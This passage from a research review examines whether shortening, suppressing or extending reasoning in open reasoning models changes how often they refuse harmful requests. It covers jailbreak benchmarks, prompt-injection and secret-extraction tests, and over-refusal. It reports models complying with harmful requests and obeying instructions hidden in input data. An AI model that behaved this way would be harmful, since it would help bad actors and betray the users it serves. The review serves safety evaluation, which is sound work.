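| Qwen3-8B | Uncompressed | 68.8 | 682 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1-Exact | 58.8 | 553 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1-Max | 58.0 | 505 |
| Qwen3-8B | "Be concise" prompt | 63.0 | 880 |
| Qwen3-8B | TokenSkip | 65.3 | 500 |
| Qwen3-8B | Preference training | 65.0 | 648 |
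| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Uncompressed | 71.5 | 1,378 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Average merge | 75.2 | 224 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Task arithmetic merge | 75.2 | 438 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | TIES merge | 64.0 | 439 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | TIES merge, "origin" variant | 62.0 | 442 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | DARE and TIES merge | 64.5 | 401 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Preference training | 82.2 | 376 |

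With 400 requests, the difference between two of these shares has a standard error of about 3.4 points, or somewhat less because both models answered the same requests. The ten-point drop with L1 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the drops of 3.5 and 3.8 points with TokenSkip and preference training could be. Errors by the judge, Llama Guard, are a smaller concern. It agreed with human annotators on 90% of a sample of 513 answers, and its mistakes went in both directions.

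No method made Qwen3-8B safer overall. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful multi-step task a model completes using tools, and L1 raised the model's score from 55.5% to between 61% and 62%. The prompt lowered the score to 52.0%, but it also led to fewer safe answers on HarmBench.

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on traces from its large reasoning model, so it is closer to the case where restoring refusals would matter. Preference training raised its safe share by 10.7 points and shortened its responses by almost three quarters. This is weak evidence that shorter reasoning restores refusals, because the TIES merges of the same model gave responses nearly as short and were 7.5 to 9.5 points less safe than the original.

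The study covers 21 compressed versions of six starting models. Sixteen of them wrote fewer tokens on HarmBench than the model they came from. Of these, twelve were less safe and four were safer. The four safer ones are the two preference-trained versions of DeepSeek's models and the two merges that scored 75.2%.

The L1 versions of the smaller models gave slightly fewer safe answers than the originals, even though these models started with few and had the most room to improve. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small maths model, gave safe answers to 21.5% of the requests, compared with 20.3% and 20.8% for its L1 versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started at 30.5%, and its L1 versions scored 29.0% and 28.8%. Preference training did a little better, at 34.8%.

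These are weak tests of brevity, though, because L1 hardly shortened the responses. Their average length went from 655 tokens to 643 and 673 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 738 to 633 and 622 in the larger one. Training a model to be brief about maths may not make it brief when it answers harmful requests, such as those for phishing emails. Preference training similarly cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 19.3% on reasoning tests but its responses by only 5% on HarmBench.

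### How a score can hide the loss

To compare methods across models, Zeng and colleagues combine safety and length into an efficiency score:

$$E = \left(\frac{S}{S_{\text{base}}}\right)^{2} \times \left(\frac{N_{\text{base}}}{N}\right)^{0.5}$$

*S* is the safe share, *N* is the average number of tokens, and "base" marks the uncompressed model. A score above 1 means a net benefit. Squaring the safety ratio and taking the square root of the length ratio gives safety more weight, but a compressed model that gives more harmful answers than the base model can still score above 1 if it saves enough tokens.

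They did so for QwQ-32B-Preview. After O1-Pruner, its safe share fell from 64.2% to 54.2%, and its average response went from 1,718 tokens to 847. The score is

$$E = \left(\frac{54.2}{64.2}\right)^{2} \times \left(\frac{1718}{847}\right)^{0.5} \approx 0.713 \times 1.424 \approx 1.02$$

which counts as a small improvement, even though harmful answers rose from about 143 to about 183 out of 400. L1-Exact cost Qwen3-8B the same ten points but saved fewer tokens, so it scores 0.81. Anyone reading only the scores would conclude that one method damaged safety and the other didn't. On the strength of scores above 1 for safety and two other qualities, Zeng and colleagues suggest that pruning may offer a favourable trade-off at this size, though they add that it's a single observation.

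The formula fixes how many safe answers a developer may trade away. Setting *E* to 1 and rearranging gives

$$\frac{N}{N_{\text{base}}} = \left(\frac{S}{S_{\text{base}}}\right)^{4}$$

so a model that halves its tokens breaks even after losing 16% of its safe answers. The formula is especially lenient towards very safe models. If the safe share drops from 99% to 98%, the number of harmful answers doubles, but a 4% saving in tokens is enough to make up for it.

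The score can also fall when the safe share hasn't changed. The "Be concise" prompt left the safe share of DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview unchanged at 21.5% but made the responses longer, so the safety score fell to 0.75. Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing the raw change in each measure alongside the score, which would prevent both misreadings.

### Overwritten safety training, or less room to reflect?

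Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses but test neither. The first is that compression overwrites safety training. Compression adjusts the same weights that refusals depend on, so training a model to reason briefly about maths could weaken refusals, as fine-tuning on harmless data often does.

This would explain why L1 did more damage to Qwen3-8B than TokenSkip or preference training, if L1 moved the weights further. L1 runs for hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, while the other two use LoRA. Similarly, Kini and colleagues found that reasoning models in general often lost more trustworthiness when their responses to trust-related prompts drifted further from those of the instruct model. Overwriting could also explain why L1 changed so little in the smaller models. They had few refusals left to overwrite, and some of their "safe" answers may just have been useless.

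The "Be concise" prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's safe share by 5.8 points without changing the weights. That drop is less than two standard errors, so it may be chance. If it is real, overwriting can't be the whole explanation.

The results don't fit the second explanation, which is that compressing a long trace leaves the model less room to notice that a request is harmful and change course. If that were the cause, shorter traces should be less safe. But TokenSkip and L1-Max brought Qwen3-8B to almost the same length, 500 and 505 tokens, with safe shares of 65.3% and 58.0%. The task arithmetic and TIES merges differ by one token in length and 11.2 points in safe share. The average merge wrote the shortest responses of all, at 224 tokens, and was safer than the model it came from.

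Other findings also give reason to doubt that the extra reasoning was protecting Qwen3-8B. Turning its thinking on without changing its weights raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), and from 18.3% to 20.0% in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026). The model may also not make its decision in the written reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites several studies in which traces did not faithfully reflect the computation behind the final answer.

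The explanation could still hold in a narrower form. Compression might remove a particular kind of reflection, and the number of tokens would be a poor measure of how much of it remains. TokenSkip mostly deletes filler, so a warning that the request is dangerous could survive in shortened form. L1's length penalty, by contrast, rewards a model for skipping any check that doesn't change the answer to a maths problem. That resembles the effort-minimizing patterns that raised harmful compliance in the experiments by Yan and colleagues, so L1 might be teaching similar patterns as well as brevity. Comparing the traces of L1-Max and TokenSkip on the same harmful requests would be a good way to test this.

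### Separating brevity from the training that produces it

The pairs of equal length are the study's most informative results because they show that how a developer shortens the reasoning can matter a great deal, even when the final length is the same. *ReasonAny* (2026) found something similar when merging a reasoning model with a safety-trained one. On a set of attacks where a lower score is safer, a TIES merge of 14-billion-parameter models scored 2.46, while the paper's own merging method scored 1.10, the same as the safety-trained model.

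Like the edited datasets, though, the equal-length pairs can't give the effect of length itself. When length does vary, between a compressed model and its starting point, the weights vary too. Write R(B) for the refusal rate of the original model when it thinks for *B* tokens, and R′(B′) for the compressed model at its shorter length *B′*. Then

$$R'(B') - R(B) = [R'(B') - R(B')] + [R(B') - R(B)]$$

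The first difference on the right is the effect of the new weights at the shorter length, and the second is the effect of shorter thinking with the old weights. Zeng and colleagues measured only the total, which is a loss of ten points for L1-Exact on Qwen3-8B. The training could have caused a larger loss that the shorter thinking partly offset.

The paper describes its average token counts both as output length and as reasoning length, so they may include the final answer. If they do, a model that refuses more will have a lower average because refusals tend to be short. Some of the fall from 1,378 tokens to 376 after preference training could then be a result of the extra refusals rather than their cause.

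Studies that train for safety and brevity together can't settle the question either, because the safety training alone could account for any improvement in safety. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), such training cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's token use on AgentHarm from over 1,000 per turn to 262 and made its behaviour safer. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also combines the two, adding a safety reward to L1's length control. These results do show that a model can be both brief and safe, which matters to a developer who wants to save tokens.

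To see how much length control reduced accuracy, Aggarwal and Welleck also gave their starting model further training with the same limit on response length but no length target. Running HarmBench on two 8-billion-parameter models, one trained with a length target and one without, would show how many refusals disappear because of the extra maths training and how many because of the length reward.

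L1 models also allow a direct test because the prompt sets the target length. A researcher could ask one L1 model to think about a harmful request for 500 tokens and then for 3,000, with the weights fixed. They could also measure the second difference in the equation without a compressed model, by holding the original Qwen3-8B to 553 tokens, the average for its L1-Exact version, and counting how often it refuses.

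## Do models refuse more when thinking is switched off or cut short?

Switching off a model's thinking doesn't change its weights, so it isolates the effect of the thinking budget better than compression does. Most open reasoning models tested this way refuse harmful requests more often with thinking off, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points. But at least one refuses them less often, and forcing a model to think for longer than usual can also raise refusals, so the number of reasoning tokens can't explain all of these results by itself.

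### Ways to suppress thinking

Special markers open and close a model's trace, and the answer follows the closing marker. Because the model continues the text it is given, an operator can write the start of the response and let the model finish it, a technique called prefilling.

The simplest way to suppress thinking is to prefill the opening and closing thinking markers with nothing between them, so that the model goes straight to its answer. Qwen3 models have a built-in version: adding /no_think to the prompt produces a thinking block with only line breaks. An operator can also prefill a very short thought and then close the block.

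With all of these methods, a model can still reason in the answer itself. Given an empty thinking block, for example, it can solve a maths problem step by step after the closing marker, so a thinking budget of zero means only that the model writes no trace before its answer.

### ZeroThink, LessThink and MoreThink

*SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of controlling the trace in six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. ZeroThink prefills an empty thinking block. LessThink prefills a single sentence, which ends "I can answer it without thinking much." MoreThink uses budget forcing, which replaces the closing marker with a continuation such as "Wait", until it has made ten replacements or the trace has reached 10,000 tokens.

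The team used 310 StrongReject (SR) requests and 250 WildJailbreak (WJ) prompts, with Llama Guard as the judge. The table gives the percentage of safe responses under greedy decoding.

| Model | SR, normal | SR, Zero | SR, Less | SR, More | WJ, normal | WJ, Zero | WJ, Less | WJ, More |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 19.2 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 31.0 | 48.8 | 92.8 | 68.4 | 61.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 36.4 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 42.2 | 49.6 | 89.2 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
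| Llama 8B | 46.6 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 61.3 | 48.8 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 42.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 73.2 | 54.8 | 97.6 | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 50.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 76.4 | 57.2 | 98.8 | 92.4 | 58.8 |
| Llama 70B | 55.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 86.9 | 67.2 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 73.6 |

All three modes scored higher than normal thinking in every model on both tests, and ZeroThink scored best or tied for best. It added 44 to 76 points on StrongReject and 32 to 48 on WildJailbreak. ZeroThink also did better under repeated sampling. When the 7-billion-parameter model answered each of 60 StrongReject requests five times, all five responses were safe for 15.0% of the requests with normal thinking and for 96.7% with ZeroThink.

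Part of this gain comes from the scoring. Llama Guard judged the trace and the answer together, so a harmful trace could make a response count as unsafe even if the model then refused. When Jiang and colleagues judged the two parts separately, 22.4% of StrongReject responses and 8.1% of WildJailbreak responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. With an empty trace, those responses would be scored as safe without any change in the answer. But the gains from ZeroThink are much larger than these shares, so many of the answers must have changed too.

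The MoreThink results are the hardest to square with a simple effect of length. If every extra reasoning token made refusal less likely, MoreThink should have produced the fewest safe responses. Instead, it beat normal thinking by 6 to 32 points on StrongReject. (On WildJailbreak the gain was under 4 points in four of the six models, which could be chance with 250 prompts.)

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a longer trace gives the model more chance to reconsider reasoning that is heading towards a harmful answer. In one of their examples, the 8-billion-parameter model is asked for napalm recipes and starts to consider household ingredients. As it is repeatedly forced to continue thinking, its trace returns several times to the point that it shouldn't provide a recipe, and it refuses. The inserted word "Wait" may matter more than the extra tokens, since it prompts the model to question what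 it has just written. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* extended thinking by blocking the closing marker, without inserting "Wait", and found little change.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Qwen3's developers built it to work with thinking on or off, so turning thinking off is less of a workaround than inserting an empty thinking block in a DeepSeek model. Yan and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models in both modes, using the same judge and threshold as in their fine-tuning experiments. The table shows the harmful compliance rate on three sets of requests and accuracy on maths problems, as percentages.

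| Model | HEx-PHI, off | HEx-PHI, on | HarmBench, off | HarmBench, on | AgentHarm, off | AgentHarm, on | Maths, off | Maths, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39 | 22.94 | 13.50 | 22.61 | 25.00 | 30.77 | 8.33 | 35.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.76 | 15.72 | 14.50 | 19.00 | 23.08 | 26.92 | 15.00 | 43.14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.63 | 23.12 | 4.52 | 30.21 | 13.46 | 28.85 | 11.67 | 42.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41 | 14.10 | 10.50 | 15.30 | 17.31 | 21.15 | 41.67 | 42.11 |

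Harmful compliance was higher with thinking on in all twelve comparisons. Some of the differences are small. Yan and colleagues used only 52 requests from AgentHarm, so for three of the models the gap there is two or three requests. The effect was much larger for Qwen3-32B, whose harmful compliance rate tripled on HEx-PHI and rose more than sixfold on HarmBench.

Yan and colleagues attribute the increase to over-reasoning, in which the model focuses on carrying out the instructions and overlooks the harm. In one of their examples, the user asks for a leveraged strategy for buying GameStop shares that will multiply profits tenfold and ignore the risks. Qwen3-4B declines with thinking off, but with thinking on it starts by restating the request and working out what the task requires. The request is fairly mild compared with others in these tests, and some careful advisers might not refuse it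 outright.

With thinking turned off, three of the four models lost well over half of their accuracy on the maths problems, which appear to be the 60 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy hardly changed, while its harmful compliance on HEx-PHI fell by almost half. Perhaps it reasoned in its answer instead, which the tag doesn't prevent. It could then still work through a maths problem at length but refuse a harmful request in its first sentence.

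### Safer, or only more reluctant?

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on StrongReject. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues tested for over-refusal in these comparisons, so the gains from switching thinking off are hard to interpret.

In a simplified picture, a model rates how dangerous each request looks and refuses when the rating passes a threshold. Thinking could make the ratings more accurate, which could reduce both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. Or it could raise the threshold, so that the model refuses fewer harmless requests but also answers more harmful ones. A test that uses only harmful requests would show refusals falling in the second case, but not whether the model had become worse at recognising danger or its threshold had risen.

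In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, with thinking on, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B complied with 26.5% of the harmful requests, while Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9%. But GPT-OSS-20B also refused 44.9% of the harmless requests, while Qwen3-8B refused 6.0%.

The researchers compared thinking on and off in these two models, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, mostly from WildJailbreak, and 2,885 harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. Easier sets such as StrongReject would have left little room for improvement in the more cautious models. For every prompt, they sampled 32 responses in each mode. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers labeled it one. They labeled a prompt "refusal" for a mode if more than 16 of its 32 answers were refusals, and "compliance" otherwise. They then counted the prompts whose label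 differed between the two modes.

Between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same label when thinking was turned on, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning answered more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. No model got better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, which is what one would expect if thinking mainly moves the threshold for refusing.

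A majority label is a coarse measure. If refusals of a harmful prompt rise from 18 to 31, its label stays the same even though harmful answers fall from 14 to 1. The researchers therefore also counted every change in a prompt's refusal rate and calculated the average change. The conclusion largely held, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

A flip rate of at most 30% is a smaller effect than ZeroThink had on WildJailbreak scores in the SafeChain experiments. The models differ, and this experiment judged only final answers, so the two results don't conflict. But some of ZeroThink's near-perfect scores could reflect a tendency to refuse harmless prompts too. With normal thinking, DeepSeek's 7- and 8-billion-parameter models refused only 3.2% and 2.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Repeating that test with an empty thinking block would show how much of the gain comes from over-refusal.

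### How many of the lost refusals come back

Switching thinking off also helps to show why a reasoning model lost refusals. If they all return, the thinking caused the loss. Any loss that remains probably comes from the way training changed the weights.

In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models with normal thinking and with an empty thinking block, along with the instruct models that four of them came from. They also had GPT-4o summarise each reasoning model's trace, then had the model answer with the summary in place of the full trace. The table shows the rejection rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o.

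| Model | SR, instruct | SR, normal | SR, empty | SR, summary | WJ, instruct | WJ, normal | WJ, empty | WJ, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 95.21 | 37.29 | 79.79 | 50.83 | 10.70 | 12.45 | 14.10 | 8.70 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 95.00 | 46.04 | 88.54 | 65.00 | 13.30 | 5.80 | 9.40 | 6.00 |
| s1.1-32B | 95.00 | 49.38 | 64.79 | 53.96 | 13.30 | 4.90 | 11.15 | 4.70 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95.63 | 89.17 | 99.17 | 93.54 | 19.50 | 28.25 | 89.10 | 31.00 |
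| QwQ-32B | – | 95.00 | 98.33 | 93.33 | – | 10.65 | 59.65 | 11.60 |

In the notation introduced earlier, the total loss is the part that remains with thinking off plus the part that thinking adds:

$$R_0 - R(L,B) = [R_0 - R(L,0)] + [R(L,0) - R(L,B)]$$

For s1.1-32B on StrongReject, this gives

$$45.62 = 30.21 + 15.41$$

An empty thinking block recovers only about a third of the lost refusals. Even without a trace, the model refuses far less than its instruct version, so most of the damage seems to be in the weights. In OpenThinker-32B, which started from the same instruct model, an empty block recovers 42.50 of the 48.96 points lost. In OpenThinker-7B, it recovers 42.50 of 57.92. Because the effect varies so much between distilled models, anyone planning to restore safety this way would need to test the particular model.

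The SafeChain experiments also tested R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and ZeroThink raised its StrongReject score by 44 points. Zhao and colleagues report a gain of only 10. Their rejection rates match the share of safe answers in their own breakdown of traces and answers, so the rates seem to be based on the answer alone. The two studies also use different judges and criteria, but the smaller gain suggests that much of the 44-point increase came from responses with harmful traces but acceptable answers.

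On WildJailbreak, the three models built on Qwen instruct models had little refusal to recover, since the instruct models themselves rejected only 10.70% and 13.30% of the prompts. The empty thinking block had a very large effect on R1-Distill-Llama-70B and a large one on QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning.

As with Qwen3, the extra refusals usually come with a loss of ability. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, an empty thinking block lowered accuracy from 71.57% to 41.17% in R1-Distill-Llama-70B and from 39.04% to 15.96% in OpenThinker-7B. Only s1.1-32B improved, from 43.77% to 48.38%. Zhao and colleagues didn't test over-refusal either.

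### An empty block also changes the format

An empty thinking block may restore refusals because it returns the model to the format in which it learned to refuse. During safety training, an instruct model normally learns to produce a refusal directly after a harmful request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* cites research showing that these refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of the response. A reasoning model starts its response with a trace instead, often in a style it learned from maths problems, so the text before the answer looks quite different from anything in its safety training. With an empty block, the answer follows the request again. On this reading, it wouldn't matter much whether the missing trace was 200 tokens long or 2,000.

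This reading could explain the reversal in GPT-OSS-20B. Some developers train models to reason through explicit safety principles before they answer. If OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B that way, the model learned to refuse with a trace in place, and removing the trace should weaken its refusals. Yan and colleagues' measurements inside Qwen3-4B also fit, since signals of refusal and compliance separate at the empty thinking block but overlap in a full trace.

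The LessThink results roughly divide the effect between the first sentence of thinking and the rest of the trace. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on WildJailbreak, the safe share drops from 89.2% with ZeroThink, which leaves the thinking block empty, to 64.0% with LessThink, which puts one sentence in it, and 49.6% with normal thinking. The first sentence therefore accounts for 25.2 of the 39.6 points lost, and the rest of the trace for 14.4. Length can hardly explain the effect of one sentence. The change in format from an empty block to a filled one could explain it, but so could the content, because the sentence commits the model to answering.

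On StrongReject, by contrast, the same sentence made almost no difference to the four largest models. They stayed at 98% or above with LessThink but fell to between 43% and 55% with normal thinking. So for plain requests, the block doesn't have to be completely empty to keep scores high, and something in the full trace lowers them.

The results with summaries also suggest that a trace's content affects refusals. In the OpenThinker models and s1.1-32B, the summaries raised StrongReject refusals far less than an empty block did, even though they are much shorter than the original traces. When Zhao and colleagues put the first sentence of the original trace before the summary, OpenThinker-7B's refusal rate fell from 50.83% to 37.50%, almost exactly its rate with normal thinking. This isn't a clean test of a smaller budget, because GPT-4o wrote the summaries from completed traces, and its wording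 may have affected the answers.

The format reading does not easily explain some of the largest gains, however. Five of the six DeepSeek models in the SafeChain experiments started as pretrained or maths-specialised base models, not instruct models, so they had no standard chat safety training for an empty block to restore. They may have learned to refuse during distillation, perhaps from examples with little or no thinking. R1-Distill-Llama-70B did start from an instruct model, but with an empty block it rejected 89.10% of WildJailbreak prompts, far more than the instruct model's 19.50%, so the increase can't be only a return to the instruct model's behaviour. DeepSeek's training may have added refusals, or an abruptly closed block may make this model less likely to answer anything difficult.

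An experiment with filler text could separate the effect of the thinking format on refusals from the effect of length. A researcher could fill the thinking block with neutral text unrelated to the request, vary its length from one sentence to several thousand tokens, and count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. If refusals dropped as soon as the block contained any text and then stayed level, the format would be responsible. If they kept falling as the filler grew, length would have its own effect.

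## Do refusals fall as the thinking budget grows?

Comparing a model with thinking on and off shows how reasoning affects refusals, but not whether a long trace has more effect than a short one. Testing that requires varying the trace length while keeping the weights fixed. When one team did this with twelve open models, refusals barely changed between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. This is evidence against a steady loss of refusals with every extra token, at least in those models. A few other experiments found that more reasoning made models safer, mostly models with some training in reasoning about safety. One small pilot found that refusals fell steeply with more reasoning.

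### How budget forcing works

Muennighoff and colleagues built budget forcing into the software that generates a model's text. The software counts tokens as the model writes its trace. It either closes the trace at the limit, optionally adding "Final Answer:", or replaces an early end marker with "Wait".

In one example, s1-32B counts the r's in "raspberry", finds two and starts to end its reasoning. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, spells out the word and finds three.

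Both interventions change more than length. Truncation makes the model answer from unfinished reasoning, which it rarely had to do in training. The words "Final Answer:" are harmless after a maths problem, but after a request for a phishing email they imply that an answer will follow, which could discourage a refusal.

The way reasoning is extended may also affect accuracy. Muennighoff and colleagues suppressed the end marker twice per question and varied the text that replaced it. With no replacement text, s1-32B scored 90.2% on MATH500 and 55.1% on GPQA. With "Wait", it scored 93.0% and 59.6%. The gaps amount to about 14 and 9 questions, so chance may have contributed, but they suggest that the inserted word itself improved accuracy.

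Suppressing the end-of-thinking marker too often can send s1-32B into a loop, and its AIME accuracy levelled off after six extensions. A looping trace gets longer without any further reasoning about the request, so if the refusal rate stays flat at very high budgets, one has to check that the model was still reasoning.

### Asking for a length in the prompt

An operator could ask the model to think for a certain number of tokens, but s1-32B didn't reliably keep to such a limit when Muennighoff and colleagues tested it on the AIME. They scored control as the share of test runs in which the reasoning stayed within its limits. Budget forcing scored 100% because the software enforces the limit. Stating a token limit in the prompt scored 40%, because the model couldn't count tokens reliably. A limit on the number of steps, at about 100 tokens each, scored 60%, and the model wrote longer steps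 when it was given fewer.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found similar results with two Qwen3 models on GSM8K. The table shows the number of reasoning tokens requested in the prompt and the average number the models wrote.

| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B wrote | Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

The largest requested length was four times the smallest, but Qwen3-8B's traces grew only 1.7-fold and the other model's 1.4-fold. Qwen3-8B exceeded the 256-token target on 82.5% of the problems. Verma concludes that both models drifted towards a length set by the problem. Accuracy hardly changed with the requested length.

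This is a serious weakness in a study of refusals. A researcher who asked for 256 and 1,024 tokens and found the same refusal rate might have compared 433 tokens with 735, which is a much weaker test. Sorting the responses by their actual length wouldn't solve the problem, because it would only test whether length and refusal are correlated.

The wording of the request is another complication, because the model reads it as part of the prompt. An instruction to think briefly may make the model less careful as well as briefer. It may also fail to shorten the output. The "Be concise" prompt, for example, lengthened Qwen3-8B's responses on HarmBench.

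Capping the total number of tokens a model writes controls length, but it can leave no room for an answer. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with thinking on and a cap of 256 tokens for the trace and answer together. The trace used all 256 tokens, the average answer length was zero, and accuracy was 8.4%. In a safety test, a judge could count an empty answer as safe, so a tight cap could appear to improve safety. Budget forcing avoids this by closing the trace and leaving room for the answer.

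### Do forced traces behave like natural ones?

Research on overthinking, in which a model reasons from a right answer to a wrong one, is a partial check on budget forcing. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced two 32-billion-parameter models, s1-32B and DeepSeek's R1-32B, to think for between 500 and 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, R1-32B's accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000.

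To test whether budget forcing had caused the decline, Zhou and colleagues also let R1-32B stop on its own on the AIME and MATH500 problems. It wrote more than 8,000 tokens in 312 of 560 cases. For traces of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens, accuracy was 52.1% when the length was natural and 52.4% when it was forced. For traces of 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, the figures were 47.3% and 48.2%. They conclude that overthinking is not an artifact of budget forcing.

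The match is reassuring but could be partly a coincidence, because R1-32B mostly wrote long traces for hard problems. When it stopped on its own, its accuracy was 71.9% for traces under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% for those over 12,000. Difficulty alone could explain this decline, while forcing explained the decline among forced traces.

Zhou and colleagues read 80 forced traces in which R1-32B had abandoned a correct answer. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered and rejected the answer. In 10, the text had become repetitive and unfocused, and the answer changed for no visible reason. So most of the reversals came from something that at least reads like reasoning, although these 10 look like artifacts.

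None of this measures refusals, but it helps in judging experiments that do. R1-32B lost less than a point of accuracy between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, so forcing at these lengths probably doesn't badly degrade a model's output. Very small budgets are more of a concern, because R1-32B had only half its best accuracy at 500 tokens. A model cut off that early might comply with a harmful request but answer too poorly for the answer to be counted as harmful. This would affect a refusal rate less than a harmful compliance rate, because a poor answer still doesn't count as a refusal.

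### From 100 tokens to 16,000

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of refusals under budget forcing. This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who merged long- and short-reasoning models. The test covers twelve open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: five from Qwen, three that DeepSeek distilled, two of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, and two STAR-1 models, which are DeepSeek models with further safety training.

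The team used both "Wait," and "Final Answer:" to enforce thinking budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. Each model received 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, covering 45 topics such as personal insults and malware. GPT-4o-mini classified each response as refusal or compliance. The results here cover only final answers, not harmful content in the trace.

Refusal rates fluctuated slightly as the thinking budget grew. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of the requests at every budget. With 450 requests, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the experiment could have missed a change of a few points but not one of 15 or 20.

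The flat trend in refusals is more trustworthy than the refusal rate itself. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Qwen3-8B complied with 51.5% of SORRY-Bench prompts when it thought for its natural length, so it refused fewer than half. That paper used a vote among four classifiers instead of GPT-4o-mini, which could easily account for much of the gap. The software that runs the model can matter too. Verma cites a 2026 survey in which changing only that software moved the jailbreak success rate by 8.9 points. Comparing a short budget in one study with a long budget in another would therefore be misleading.

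The extra tokens did change other behaviour. Wu and colleagues also tested resistance to injected instructions, which are commands hidden in material the model is given to work on. In one example, the model has to explain a law on financial disclosure, but the text of the law ends with an instruction to say what a book is made of. QwQ-32B ignored such instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. When users tried to trick it into revealing a secret from its own instructions, it kept the secret about 60% of the time with the smallest budget and 80% with the largest. QwQ-32B was evidently still using its longer traces, so it's unlikely that its refusals stayed flat only because the extra reasoning was repetitive.

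The prompts probably explain the contrast. For the injection and secret-keeping tests, Wu and colleagues wrote the relevant rule into the prompt, for instance that the model must not follow instructions found in the data. They attribute the gains mainly to these rules, which a model with a larger thinking budget can better recognise and follow. They sent the SORRY-Bench requests without any rule, on the grounds that the models should refuse them anyway.

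The paper attributes the flat refusals to harmful requests often being ambiguous, so that more thinking doesn't settle what to do. The lack of a written refusal policy in the SORRY-Bench prompts seems at least as likely a cause. Adding one would show which matters more, since the requests would be just as ambiguous as before.

An earlier paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba and colleagues, 2025), found the same split in o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, more computation made both models more robust to a range of attacks but did little for harmful requests. The agreement strengthens the finding somewhat because the models are so different. But Zaremba and colleagues describe their method only as increasing the number of decoding steps, so it's hard to say how closely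 it resembles budget forcing.

The flat refusal rates that Wu and colleagues found are harder to reconcile with the results of SafeChain's MoreThink mode, which also inserted "Wait" and raised safety scores on StrongReject. Both studies tested DeepSeek's distilled 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, but longer traces helped a great deal in SafeChain and made little difference in the other study. SafeChain used different requests and judged the trace and the answer together. It also compared MoreThink with natural thinking, while Wu and colleagues set every length themselves. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

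### Past the natural stopping point

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* includes a test on harder prompts, using the same harmful and harmless ones as its on/off comparison. The harmful prompts come from WildJailbreak and FORTRESS, a set of 500 adversarial prompts that experts wrote about subjects such as terrorism, weapons and financial crime.

The researchers set the budget as a share of each trace's natural length. Below 100%, they cut the trace at that point and made the model answer. Above 100%, they blocked the marker that ends the trace and let the model generate a different token instead, without inserting "Wait".

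Forcing models to think past their natural stopping point made little further difference to how often they refused harmful or harmless prompts. This agrees with the flat results on SORRY-Bench and comes from a cleaner method of extending the reasoning. Up to the natural stopping point, a larger budget tended to move each model in the same direction as switching thinking on. Three of the four models complied more with both kinds of prompt, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both.

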